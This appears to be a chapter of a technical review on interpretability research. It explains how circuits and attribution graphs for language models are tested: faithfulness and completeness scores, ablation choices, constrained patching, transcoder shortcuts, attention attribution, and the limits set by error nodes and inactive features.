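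Addition suits this approach unusually well because the researchers could run every input in the chosen range, and because many of the steps take place at the equals sign, where features can connect through the residual stream without attention. The virtual weights still omit how the two numbers reach the equals sign, since attention carries them there. Most tasks have too many inputs to list, and Ameisen and colleagues found the connections across the whole model rather difficult to understand.

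## Testing whether a circuit describes the model

A circuit can make sense to a reader and still be a poor description of the model. When a circuit covers a whole task, researchers usually test it by switching off everything else in the model and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. An attribution graph covers a single prompt and consists of many hypotheses about which features affect which. To test these, researchers change some features in the original model and check whether others respond as the graph predicts.

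### Faithfulness

Marks and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $M$ as

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m(M)$ is the full model's average metric over a set of inputs, $m(C)$ is the average when every node outside the circuit is set to its average value at that word position, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the average when every node is set this way. In sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", the average values still carry the information that a verb comes next, but not whether the subject is singular or plural. The baseline $m(\varnothing)$ therefore measures how well the model does with information about the task but none about the specific sentence.

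In a made-up example, the metric averages 3.0 for the full model, 0.5 when every node is set to its average value, and 1.0 when only the circuit is left intact. The circuit's faithfulness is then (1.0 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 0.2.

The 86-node circuit for agreement across a relative clause has a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning that it kept only 21% of the model's performance. Marks and colleagues studied a 223-node circuit with the same score in the larger model Gemma-2-2B. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), points out that the circuits they interpreted were smaller than the ones that did well on this test. Averaged over four kinds of agreement sentence, retaining most of the model's performance took about 100 nodes for Pythia-70M and about 500 for Gemma-2-2B.

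Even the higher scores need qualification. Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness on sentences they hadn't used to find the circuit, which is stricter than reusing the same ones. But they left the first third of each circuit out of the test, because many early features respond to specific words and the new sentences contained different words. The circuits also include error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Some of the faithfulness comes from these nodes, since removing the ones in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

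The score also doesn't test the circuit's edges. The experiment ablates nodes, so any two nodes that remain can still affect each other, whether or not the circuit has an edge between them. The faithfulness of 0.21 for the 86 nodes would therefore be the same if the circuit had different edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls this source-level evaluation and warns that it can make a circuit look better than it is, because effects can pass through connections that the discovery method never found. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections in the circuit.

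### Ablating the circuit itself

The completeness test instead ablates the circuit, leaves the rest of the model intact and computes the same ratio. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, the remaining nodes should do no better than the baseline. A perfect circuit therefore has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes. The name is confusing because attribution graphs have a different completeness score, which measures how little of the nodes' input comes from errors and for which higher is better.

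The faithfulness and completeness tests detect different mistakes. Suppose two nodes do the same job and either is enough. A circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1. When we ablate that circuit, the other node still produces the behaviour, so the completeness test gives 1 instead of 0, which shows that the circuit is missing something.

Suppose three nodes form a chain, and the circuit contains only the middle one. Ablating that node breaks the chain, so the completeness test gives a perfect 0. But the middle node has no effect without the other two, so the faithfulness is also 0.

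The problem with the chain could plausibly arise in real models. Marks and colleagues eliminated the model's performance on agreement by ablating only a few nodes from their feature circuits, even though they left all the SAE errors in place. This is good evidence that those nodes matter, but it also means a tiny circuit can do well on the completeness test while leaving out most of what the model needs.

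### Scores above 1 and below 0

Faithfulness can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, as Hanna and Mueller found with their circuits for garden-path sentences in Pythia-70M. A circuit of 155 features had a faithfulness of 0.20 for sentences like "The guitarist knew the song", which could end there or continue with "was too long". A circuit of 65 features scored 3.48 for sentences like "After the politician signed the bill".

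A score above 1 means the circuit moves the metric further from the baseline than the full model does. This can happen when the circuit leaves out nodes that move the metric back toward the baseline. In an invented example, the baseline is 0, and the full model has some features that together add 5 to the metric and others that together subtract 4, so its metric is 1. If the circuit keeps features that add 4 and features that subtract 1, its metric is 3, which gives a faithfulness of 3.

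Hanna and Mueller think the score was 3.48 because the circuit lacks many of the features that promote the garden-path reading, in which the politician signed the bill. When they lowered the threshold to include more features, the score slowly approached 1, though not steadily. It took many hundreds of features to get close to 1 for Pythia-70M and more than a thousand for Gemma-2-2B. Their Gemma-2-2B circuits of about 180 features scored only 0.07 and 0.23.

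By the same arithmetic, a circuit can score 1 on faithfulness and still be missing much of the model's computation on both sides. In the invented example, a circuit that keeps 3 of the 5 and 2 of the 4 also gives a metric of 1.

Scores can also be negative if the circuit leaves the model doing worse than the baseline. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library for finding and testing circuits, reports negative scores instead of rounding them up to zero. This distinguishes a circuit that pushes the model towards the wrong answer, with a score of −0.5 for example, from one that does nothing and scores 0.

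The features in a circuit can matter even if the circuit scores poorly. Hanna and Mueller tested the features in their circuit by changing their activity. In "After the politician signed the bill", they switched on subject features and switched off object features at "bill", and moved the activity of end-of-clause features from "bill" back to "signed". Pythia-70M then gave "was" a higher probability than a comma, reversing its usual ranking. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The result also held on a benchmark with nearly 8,000 sentences of each type, although they had found the features using only 24.

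Part of the evidence on Gemma-2-2B was weaker. For "The guitarist knew the song", the intervention raised the probability of a full stop from 0.000005 to 0.004 and reduced that of "was" to almost nothing. The full stop became more likely than "was", but both were so unlikely that the model would almost certainly have written something else.

### How the ablation changes the score

The scores also depend on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same method. They then retested the best-known circuit from these studies, a set of attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The original study had reported that the circuit recovered 87%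 of the model's logit difference between the two names.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use values from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every word position, ignoring the positions specified in the circuit | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt and then average, instead of averaging first | Substantially higher |

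The version that best matches the original hypothesis, which ablates edges and respects word positions, gave a median well above 100%. Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between prompts. The middle half could span 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Such outliers arise easily when the full model barely prefers one name, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

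Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no correct choice of ablation, because the choice is part of what defines the task. They show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about word positions, which is the same for every input. The edge belongs in the circuit if ablation sets its value to zero, which destroys the information, but not if ablation replaces the value with one from another input, which changes nothing. Three automatic methods had seemed unable to recover the correct circuit for this model, but they recovered it perfectly once the reference circuit and the search used the same kind of ablation.

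This makes it hard to compare the two scores of about 0.2 for feature circuits. Marks and colleagues replace nodes with their averages, so their circuit only has to carry what differs between sentences. Hanna and Mueller set features to zero, so their circuit also has to supply what all the sentences have in common. Hanna and Mueller also compute a ratio for each sentence before averaging, which gives more weight to sentences where the full model is close to its baseline, because the denominator is small. Garden-path sentences are ambiguous, so some of the 3.48 may come from small denominators as well as from missing features.

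### Good scores for the wrong circuit

Faithfulness can rank circuits wrongly even when they are the same size and were found by the same automatic method for the same task. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared such circuits on InterpBench, a benchmark with a reference circuit for each task. Sometimes the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on new inputs than another circuit the method had already found. Changing the type of ablation could also change which circuit ranked higher.

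The risk is greater when a program searches for circuits with high faithfulness, because it may find ones that exploit the test. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to find circuits by reinforcement learning, compares this to reward hacking and adds three checks. The circuit should contain the components that people had already found, ablating it should destroy the behaviour, and a random circuit of the same size should do badly. The random circuit is a useful control for feature circuits too, since it would show how much of a score comes from leaving that many nodes intact. The check against earlier human work is harder to apply, because most feature circuits have no accepted answer to compare with.

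### Constrained patching

Ameisen and colleagues test attribution graphs by changing features in the original model. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature contributes to many layers, and adding the change at each of those layers in turn as the model runs can count the same effect twice. For example, if a feature in layer 1 contributes to the MLP outputs of layers 2 and 3, the change at layer 2 may already cause the MLP in layer 3 to produce part of the change that the experiment then adds there.

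Their solution is constrained patching:

1. Run the model normally on the prompt and record every MLP output and attention pattern.
2. Choose a range of layers. Within it, adjust each recorded MLP output by the change in the feature's activation times its decoder vector for that layer.
3. Run the model again with the MLP outputs in the range fixed at these adjusted values, and with the original attention patterns. After the range ends, the MLPs respond normally.

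The MLPs inside the range don't respond to the change, so no effect is counted twice, but this also removes indirect effects inside the range. On the prompt that calls for "DAG", features for the word "Analytics" act mostly through features such as "say _A" and "say DA_", in layer 13 and above. Extending the range towards layer 13 includes more of the "Analytics" features' own contributions. Extending it further freezes the layers through which they act, and the effect on the output shrinks. Ameisen and colleagues try different end layers and use the one that suppresses the logit most, so their diagrams show the effects at the most favourable setting they tried.

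Constrained patching confirms direct edges almost automatically, because it sends the source's decoder vectors along the same fixed routes that the edge's weight adds up. The effects after the patched range are more informative, because there the original model's MLPs respond to the change and may or may not activate the next features in the graph.

An alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features within the range, so indirect effects can develop there too. Ameisen and colleagues consider it less suitable for checking a particular edge because it relies on the transcoder to predict how later features respond, and the errors can build up from layer to layer.

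### Why features have to go below zero

Setting a feature to zero often has too little effect to change the model's answer, so Ameisen and colleagues usually multiply its activation by −1 or a more negative number. Multiplying by −1 turns an activation of 4 into −4, which is twice the change from setting it to zero. On the acronym prompt, doing this to the "say _A" group hardly affected the output, and they had to use a factor of −5. That group contains only one feature, compared with six in "say D_", and it affects the output mainly through another group.

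They suspect that the experiments capture only part of each mechanism. Some of the rest may lie in layers outside the range, in the transcoder's errors, or in other features with the same role. The last possibility fits Chen and colleagues' finding that most cross-layer transcoder features have no measurable effect when removed one at a time.

Setting a feature to a negative value weakens the evidence. A feature's activation is never negative when the model runs normally, so the experiment puts the model in a state that no prompt would produce. If the expected features weaken and unrelated ones don't, this supports the direction of the edges in the graph, but it doesn't show that the feature's normal activity has as large an effect as the graph implies.

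### How well graphs predict effects

Individual case studies could be lucky, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran three broader tests.

In the first test, they removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Influence, the score used for pruning, was the best of three predictors of the size of this change, followed by the direct edge to the logit and then the feature's activation.

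The second test again removed each feature, but measured how much the activations of later features changed, relative to their original values. Across pairs of features, the Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence of one feature on the other was 0.72. Spearman correlation compares rankings, and 1 means that both put the pairs in the same order. The correlation is fairly high, and few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or the reverse. But the test ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, and some of the agreement is automatic because the pairs include direct connections.

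The third test compared the whole local replacement model with the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in both, with attention patterns frozen, and measured how the internal activations shifted at each later layer. One layer on, the cosine similarity between the two shifts was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The squared error was about 0.4 times the squared size of the original model's shift. At later layers the match declined. The shifts still pointed in related directions for a while, but their sizes could become completely wrong, and larger dictionaries made this worse. The researchers suspect the replacement model's fixed normalisation is the cause, since the original model rescales its activations after a change.

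This drift is a serious limitation because paths in a graph often cross many layers. The case studies can succeed despite it because they typically change a whole group of features, check only whether other groups go up or down, and use the most effective range of layers. In principle, a graph should predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature, but the third test shows that it can't yet do this when the features are many layers apart.

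A replication can reproduce an experiment's results without confirming the proposed mechanism. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated the work on planned rhymes with smaller open models, and interventions affected the rhymes in the same pattern as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But it couldn't find any features for the planned word at the end of the first line, and the original explanation depends on those features. It also warns that an intervention can distort the behaviour used to measure its effect. The smaller models may not plan rhymes in the same way. If so, the pattern of effects alone can't show whether a model plans.

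### The right output by a different route

An attribution graph directly explains a transcoder-based substitute for the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the explanation applies to the original model only if the substitute is faithful to it. Matching outputs is not enough for mechanistic faithfulness, which also requires the substitute to use the same steps as the model. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, illustrates the difference with sorting algorithms, which can put a list in the same order by entirely different steps.

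Cross-layer transcoders may have a built-in tendency to fail here. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, shows this with a small network built by hand to compute

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

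$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1; otherwise both are 0. The same goes for $g$ and $h$ with the other pair. The second layer has a single neuron, $\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 only if both pairs differ. The network therefore needs two steps, and the second depends on the results of the first.

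A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features were active. Eight features in the first layer worked as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the answer into the second layer's output. A graph built from this transcoder would show the answer coming straight from the inputs. Per-layer transcoders can't skip the second step this way, and they recovered both steps.

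The training loss favours the shortcut because it penalises each active feature according to the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{4}=2$, whereas four separate features, each writing a vector of length 1 to one layer, have a total length of 4. Using an already active early feature to produce the outputs of later layers therefore adds less to the penalty than using separate features, even if the model computes those outputs in several steps.

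### Does this happen in language models?

The evidence from real models is less direct, because nobody knows their true circuits. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the direct contributions to the top logit came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, but about equally from all layers with per-layer transcoders.

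The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different conclusions about the same prompt. The MIT software licence contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". When Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell", the per-layer graph includes general features for present-tense verbs, which combine with features for forms of "sell". The cross-layer graph has no equivalent verb features and looks like pure memorisation, with the prediction coming almost directly from the words of the licence.

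Interventions suggest that the verb features are real. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model can't have memorised. The researchers concede that the model may still rely on a lookup table to complete the real licence, in which case the cross-layer graph would be the accurate one.

Critics questioned whether the toy example matters if the transcoder always gives the right output. One asked for inputs on which the transcoder and the network disagree, arguing that faithfulness is about predicting behaviour in new situations. This would be easy to test. With $a=3$, $b=-1$ and $c=d=1$, the first layer gives $e=3$ and the second gives 2, so the network evaluates the expression as true even though $c$ and $d$ are the same. There is no particular reason to expect a lookup table fitted to inputs of 1 and −1 to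 make this mistake.

Georg Lange, one of the researchers, agreed that a faithful replacement should behave similarly on other data, but didn't accept this as the definition of faithfulness. Two models might multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They would give the same answers, but a description of how one works would be wrong about the other. The critic replied that a wrong circuit only matters if it leads to wrong predictions. Accurate predictions may be enough for someone who wants to know how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs, but someone checking whether a model uses the reasoning steps it writes out needs a circuit that also matches how the model computes its answer.

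Another critic suggested that the dictionary might just have lacked a feature in the licence example. The reply was that such gaps are not accidents if the training loss encourages them. One proposed remedy is to penalise the decoder vector for each layer separately, which would remove the discount. But a commenter who had tried this while training transcoders for Qwen-3 saw little change in how the active features were spread across layers. Another is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would at least prevent the longest shortcuts.

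Per-layer transcoders may not solve the problem either. In the perturbation tests by Ameisen and colleagues, they had about the same cosine similarity to the original model as cross-layer transcoders. Their errors were smaller one layer after the perturbation, but then grew slightly faster in the largest dictionaries.

### Editing a classifier

A more practical test is whether a circuit helps someone change the model as they intended. The professor-and-nurse classifier described earlier is an example. The method, which Marks and colleagues call SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), removes the features that seem irrelevant to the task. One can then also retrain the final classification step on the original data.

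The table shows the results on the balanced set of biographies, with and without this extra step. The gender columns give the share of answers that match the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Pythia-70M: profession | Pythia-70M: gender | Gemma-2-2B: profession | Gemma-2-2B: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
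| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

Removing the same number of random features made almost no difference, so the improvement depends on which features the researchers chose. For Gemma-2-2B, they removed 43 of the circuit's 46 features. This removed most of the gender bias but also reduced the classifier's ability to recognise professions. Retraining restored this ability without bringing the bias back, even though gender still perfectly predicted profession in the training data. Both retrained classifiers did as well as ones trained on balanced data.

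Average accuracy can be high even when accuracy is low for one group, such as male nurses. The original Pythia-70M classifier had an accuracy of 24.4% on its worst-performing group. SHIFT raised this to 76.0%, and retraining then raised it to 89.0%.

The test is convincing because Marks and colleagues used no labelled examples that separate gender from profession. But it was a fairly easy case, since they had designed the task and knew that gender was the misleading signal. They also chose what to remove using only the circuit's nodes and their labels, so the success of SHIFT is no evidence that the edges are right.

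## Parts of the computation the graph does not show

A circuit can pass its tests and still omit the step that decided the answer. Attribution graphs have three such gaps because they hold attention patterns fixed, insert each error as a vector with no causes, and include only the features active on the prompt. The SAE feature circuits in Marks and colleagues' work have some but not all of these gaps.

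### Why a head attended to one word and not another

One prompt for Claude 3.5 Haiku mentions visits to an Aunt Sally and ends with "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for this prompt, features for the first "Sally" have direct edges to features that promote the word and to its logit. These edges show that the model copied the name from the prompt, but not why it copied "Sally" rather than another word there, such as "feeling" or "sad".

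Researchers had already explained this in toy transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. Those models contain induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came after it. Here the current word is "Aunt", which was followed by "Sally" the last time it appeared. Because older methods could trace this, Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph might count as a kind of step backward.

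The missing step is harder to guess for other prompts. In one example, Haiku has to choose the year the Second World War ended from the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" back to features for tokens that follow "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

The graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it has no edges for a feature's effect on them. A feature that works by directing attention may therefore look unimportant. For example, the word "National" has very little influence in the graph for the acronym "DAG", and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through the attention patterns.

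In SAE circuits, attention patterns can change when a feature changes, so a feature that directs attention can have a total effect and edges. But an edge doesn't show whether the source feature changed what a head copied or where the head attended.

The gap matters most when the model has to pick something out of the prompt, such as a name to repeat or an option to choose. Ameisen and colleagues selected case studies where this wasn't the main difficulty, and found many other prompts for which the graphs were "essentially useless". The usual quality scores, replacement and completeness, don't measure this gap. They only penalise errors, so a graph that runs straight from "Sally" to "Sally" can score well.

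### Dividing an attention score among pairs of features

An attention head first computes a score for each pair of positions, and the softmax function then turns these scores into the attention pattern. Let $x_i$ be the residual stream vector at the position that is attending (the query) and $x_j$ the vector at a position it could attend to (the key). Leaving aside a scaling factor and any adjustment for word position, the score is

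$$S_{ij} = x_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_j,$$

where $W_{QK}$ contains only trained weights. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, replace both vectors with their SAE decompositions and multiply out:

$$S_{ij} = \sum_{p}\sum_{q} f_p(x_i)\, f_q(x_j)\; v_p^{T}\, W_{QK}\, v_q \;+\; \text{terms with biases and errors}.$$

Each term in the double sum belongs to one feature at the query and one at the key, and the terms add up exactly to the score. Kamath and colleagues call this decomposition QK attribution.

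As an invented example, suppose a "correct answer" feature has an activation of 3 at option B of a multiple-choice question, and an "about to answer" feature has an activation of 2 at the last position. If $v_p^{T} W_{QK} v_q$ is 0.5 for this pair, the pair contributes 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score. Suppose also that the query's bias adds 1 to B's score, the other two options score 0, and the head can attend only to the three options. B then gets 96% of the attention. Without the "about to answer" feature, B's score would be 1 and it would get 58%, so the head would still favour the correct answer, but less strongly.

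With 100 active features at each position, a single head's attention score between two positions is divided among 10,000 pairs of features, which would be too many to study if they all mattered. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives some evidence that they don't. In its example, most of the interactions were weak, and one pair's was much stronger than any other. The paper also separates each position's average activity from what is specific to the text, which helps to show whether a head attends to a word from every position or only from particular ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides the attention score among pairs of components of the head's weights instead of pairs of features.

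### Finding the heads behind an edge

Using these attributions in a circuit also requires knowing which attention heads carry each edge. This is hard to compute with transcoder features because the number of chains of heads behind an edge grows exponentially with the number of layers the edge spans.

Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by using SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then spans only one layer and can't pass through a chain of heads. The contribution of head $h$ to the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$, which they call its head loading, is

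$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{T}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\right) A^h_{ts},$$

where $A^h_{ts}$ is the head's attention from the target's position to the source's. This formula includes the target's activation $a_t$, which the edge weights in an ordinary attribution graph don't, so the two kinds of number aren't comparable.

Without transcoders, the edges that pass through MLPs are no longer linear. They may be hard to interpret, or may hold only for the exact prompt under study.

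Kamath and colleagues also tried two designs that add features for attention. One uses SAEs trained on the outputs of the attention layers. The other uses multi-token transcoders, whose features move between positions through a learned mixture of the model's attention patterns. In both cases, reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

Neither design would have been enough. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues had already combined attention-output features with cross-layer transcoders, and found that this helped less than they expected. The attention-output features showed at which layer and position information moved, but a reader could often guess this from the transcoder features. They also couldn't explain why a head attended where it did. Multi-token transcoders can't explain this either, because they reuse the original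 attention patterns.

### What attention attribution found

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found two steps:

1. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to the word before it, mainly because features for first names at the query interact with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the key. These heads carry over the information that the name belongs to an aunt.
2. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally". They favour names in general, and names of aunts and uncles in particular.

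To test the second step, the researchers suppressed the features for names of aunts and uncles at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads use them to compute attention. The model stopped copying and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This required changing between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. When the researchers froze the attention of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough, so other heads were probably compensating. The explanation also leaves out word order, which should matter if a text mentions several aunts.

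On the multiple-choice question, the important heads attend to positions where "correct answer" features are active, and they do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues weakened these features at the correct option, 1945, and added them at a wrong option, which changed the model's answer.

Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. Surprisingly, they found no clear evidence that the model recalled the colour of bananas and compared it with "yellow". They traced the answer back to features at "banana", many of them generic features for nouns. When they changed "yellow" to "red", so that the answer became "No", the features at "banana" differed somewhat, but not in a way that explained the new answer.

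The clearer difference was in the attention heads. Some, called concordance heads, attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, while others, called discordance heads, do so when they clash. An ordinary attribution graph adds up the contributions of all the heads, so it would not show the comparison that determines the answer. Adding a single "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seem to distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

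### From one example to a rule

A head's attention to a word also depends on the scores of all the other words. In the invented example, if option C also scored 4, option B's share of the attention would fall from 96% to about 50%, although every term in B's own score would stay the same. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every position, but they have to look through them by hand to find out why the head didn't attend elsewhere.

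Explaining single examples may also give a misleading picture of what a head does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined the answer-selection head on ordinary text and found no multiple-choice questions among the examples where it was most active. The head seems to help the model repeat earlier content more generally, by matching features that mark something as relevant with features that indicate the model is about to use it.

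Another head connects the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The attributions for individual years suggested that the head did this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tested each year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, a limit the attributions had not shown.

Feature pairs can explain attention that looks senseless from the words alone. In one text, a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The strongest pair was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambia feature at "a", which an earlier head had copied there from the name of a Zambian charity. The later head tended, in other tests, to attend between places that don't belong together. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", its attention to "a" dropped from 0.87 to 0.08.

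### Attention nodes and sparser models

Attention can also have its own nodes in the graph. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa, which replaces an attention layer with a larger number of sparsely active heads. Each head writes in only one direction, much like an SAE feature. The query and key calculations stay as complex as in the original heads, because simplifying them made the replacement much less accurate.

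The research group OpenMOSS has combined Lorsa with transcoders into what it calls complete replacement models. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced that Neuronpedia users can make graphs based on such a model for Qwen3-1.7B. Selecting an attention node shows the pairs of features that contribute most to its attention.

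This is the most accessible way to include attention in a feature circuit, but Luger and colleagues are concerned that it splits a single behaviour into many nodes if each unit can write in only one direction. A head that copies words, for example, has to write in many directions, depending on the word. Lin and colleagues also don't report how much of these graphs runs through error nodes, and that share was the reason Kamath and colleagues rejected their own designs with attention features.

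A more drastic option is to change the model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) add a gate to every attention connection and train the model to close as many gates as possible without predicting text much worse. In GPT-2, 0.22% of the connections remained active, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 0.44% remained active, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

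They then trained cross-layer transcoders for both versions of GPT-2 and compared ten pruned attribution graphs. To account for 90% of an edge, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs. Computing these contributions took minutes per graph instead of hours. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the effect of "large" on the logit of "small", compared with more than forty in ordinary GPT-2.

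In the sparse model, features for both "opposite" and "large" determined what these five heads attended to. Kamath and colleagues found something similar in Haiku with a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit". When they suppressed the "opposite" features in the relevant queries, the model began to produce words similar to "petit" instead of "grand". But in general, a sparsified model may compute its predictions differently from the original, even though it predicts text about as well. Someone who wants to check a model already in use therefore can't rely on a circuit from a sparsified version.

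### Where the trace runs into an error

Kamath and colleagues couldn't fully explain the multiple-choice answer. The "correct answer" features seem to come from features for the question and features that link 1945 to the end of the war. The researchers couldn't find out how this information moves between positions because error nodes hid the inputs. In a graph built from transcoders, the trace stops at an error node because the construction inserts each error as a fixed vector.

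In the worst cases, reconstruction errors hide nearly all of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for harmful software with scrambled spelling and capitalisation. The model refused, and features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply. But almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what the model had detected in them. Such text was rare in the transcoder's training data, so the transcoder probably reconstructed the activations badly. This is unfortunate because people often want explanations for strange inputs. Rare subjects may cause similar errors, since even a dictionary with millions of features doesn't have one for every concept the model represents.

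Better dictionaries help up to a point. Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones, and that adding features helped a great deal but with diminishing returns. More recent gains have been smaller. Zhuo and colleagues compared two versions of a cross-layer transcoder, each with 360 active features per token, on 100 prompts. Letting the number of active features vary from layer to layer, instead of fixing it for each layer, raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by only 0.008.

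Letting more features be active at once also reduces the errors, but it makes the graph larger. In a 2025 review, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others recommend training transcoders with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the extra ones. This gave better replacement scores than training for the final number directly. Even so, they report that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

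Replacing an error with features doesn't always explain it either. Ameisen and colleagues point out that their labels are usually much too coarse to account for exactly when a feature is active. A feature with a vague label can leave as much unexplained as an error node, but it is still treated as explained in the replacement score.

### Features that stay silent

Attribution graphs have no nodes for inactive features. This is usually convenient because it leaves out millions of irrelevant features, but sometimes the output depends on a feature being inactive.

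Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar people suppress them. On a prompt about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive and the model answers. On a prompt about the invented name "Michael Batkin", nothing suppresses them. If the model makes up facts about someone it knows little about, the important question is why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph for that prompt doesn't include them.

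Suppose, with invented numbers, that a question adds 5 to the preactivation of a "can't answer" feature and features for a familiar name subtract 6. The total is −1, so the feature is silent. Suppose also that each unit of its activation lowers the logit of the correct answer by 0.8. Removing the name features would then raise its activation to 5 and lower that logit by 4. The name features therefore add 4 to the logit by keeping the "can't answer" feature silent, but no path in the graph shows this. If the name features subtracted only 3, the "can't answer" feature's activation would be 2, and the graph would show both the feature and the negative edges into it.

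An attribution graph is therefore a poor guide to why a model didn't do something, such as refuse a request or admit that it didn't know. Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph by hand, but they first have to suspect that it matters, and there are tens of millions of features to choose from.

Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and focusing on features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. This narrows the search considerably, but someone has to choose the right contrast, so the method partly loses the ability of attribution graphs to reveal mechanisms nobody had thought to look for. The comparison can also turn up irrelevant differences. For example, basketball features would probably be active only on the prompt about Michael Jordan.

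Marks-style circuits that use two inputs compare feature activations between them, so a feature that is inactive on one input but active on the other can get a high score. With no second input and a replacement value of zero, an inactive feature always scores zero, so the circuit, like an attribution graph, does not show whether the feature's inactivity matters.

*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) compares large sets of prompts instead of pairs. It scores features by how strongly the input drives them, how strongly active features suppress them, and how often removing them changes the model's behaviour.

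Ameisen and colleagues suggest another approach, removing active features one at a time to see which inactive features turn on. This wouldn't need a contrasting prompt, but it could miss features that several others suppress together. If four name features each subtracted 2 from the "can't answer" feature in the example, removing any one of them would leave that feature's preactivation at −1, and it would stay inactive.

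## Whether features or neurons make better nodes

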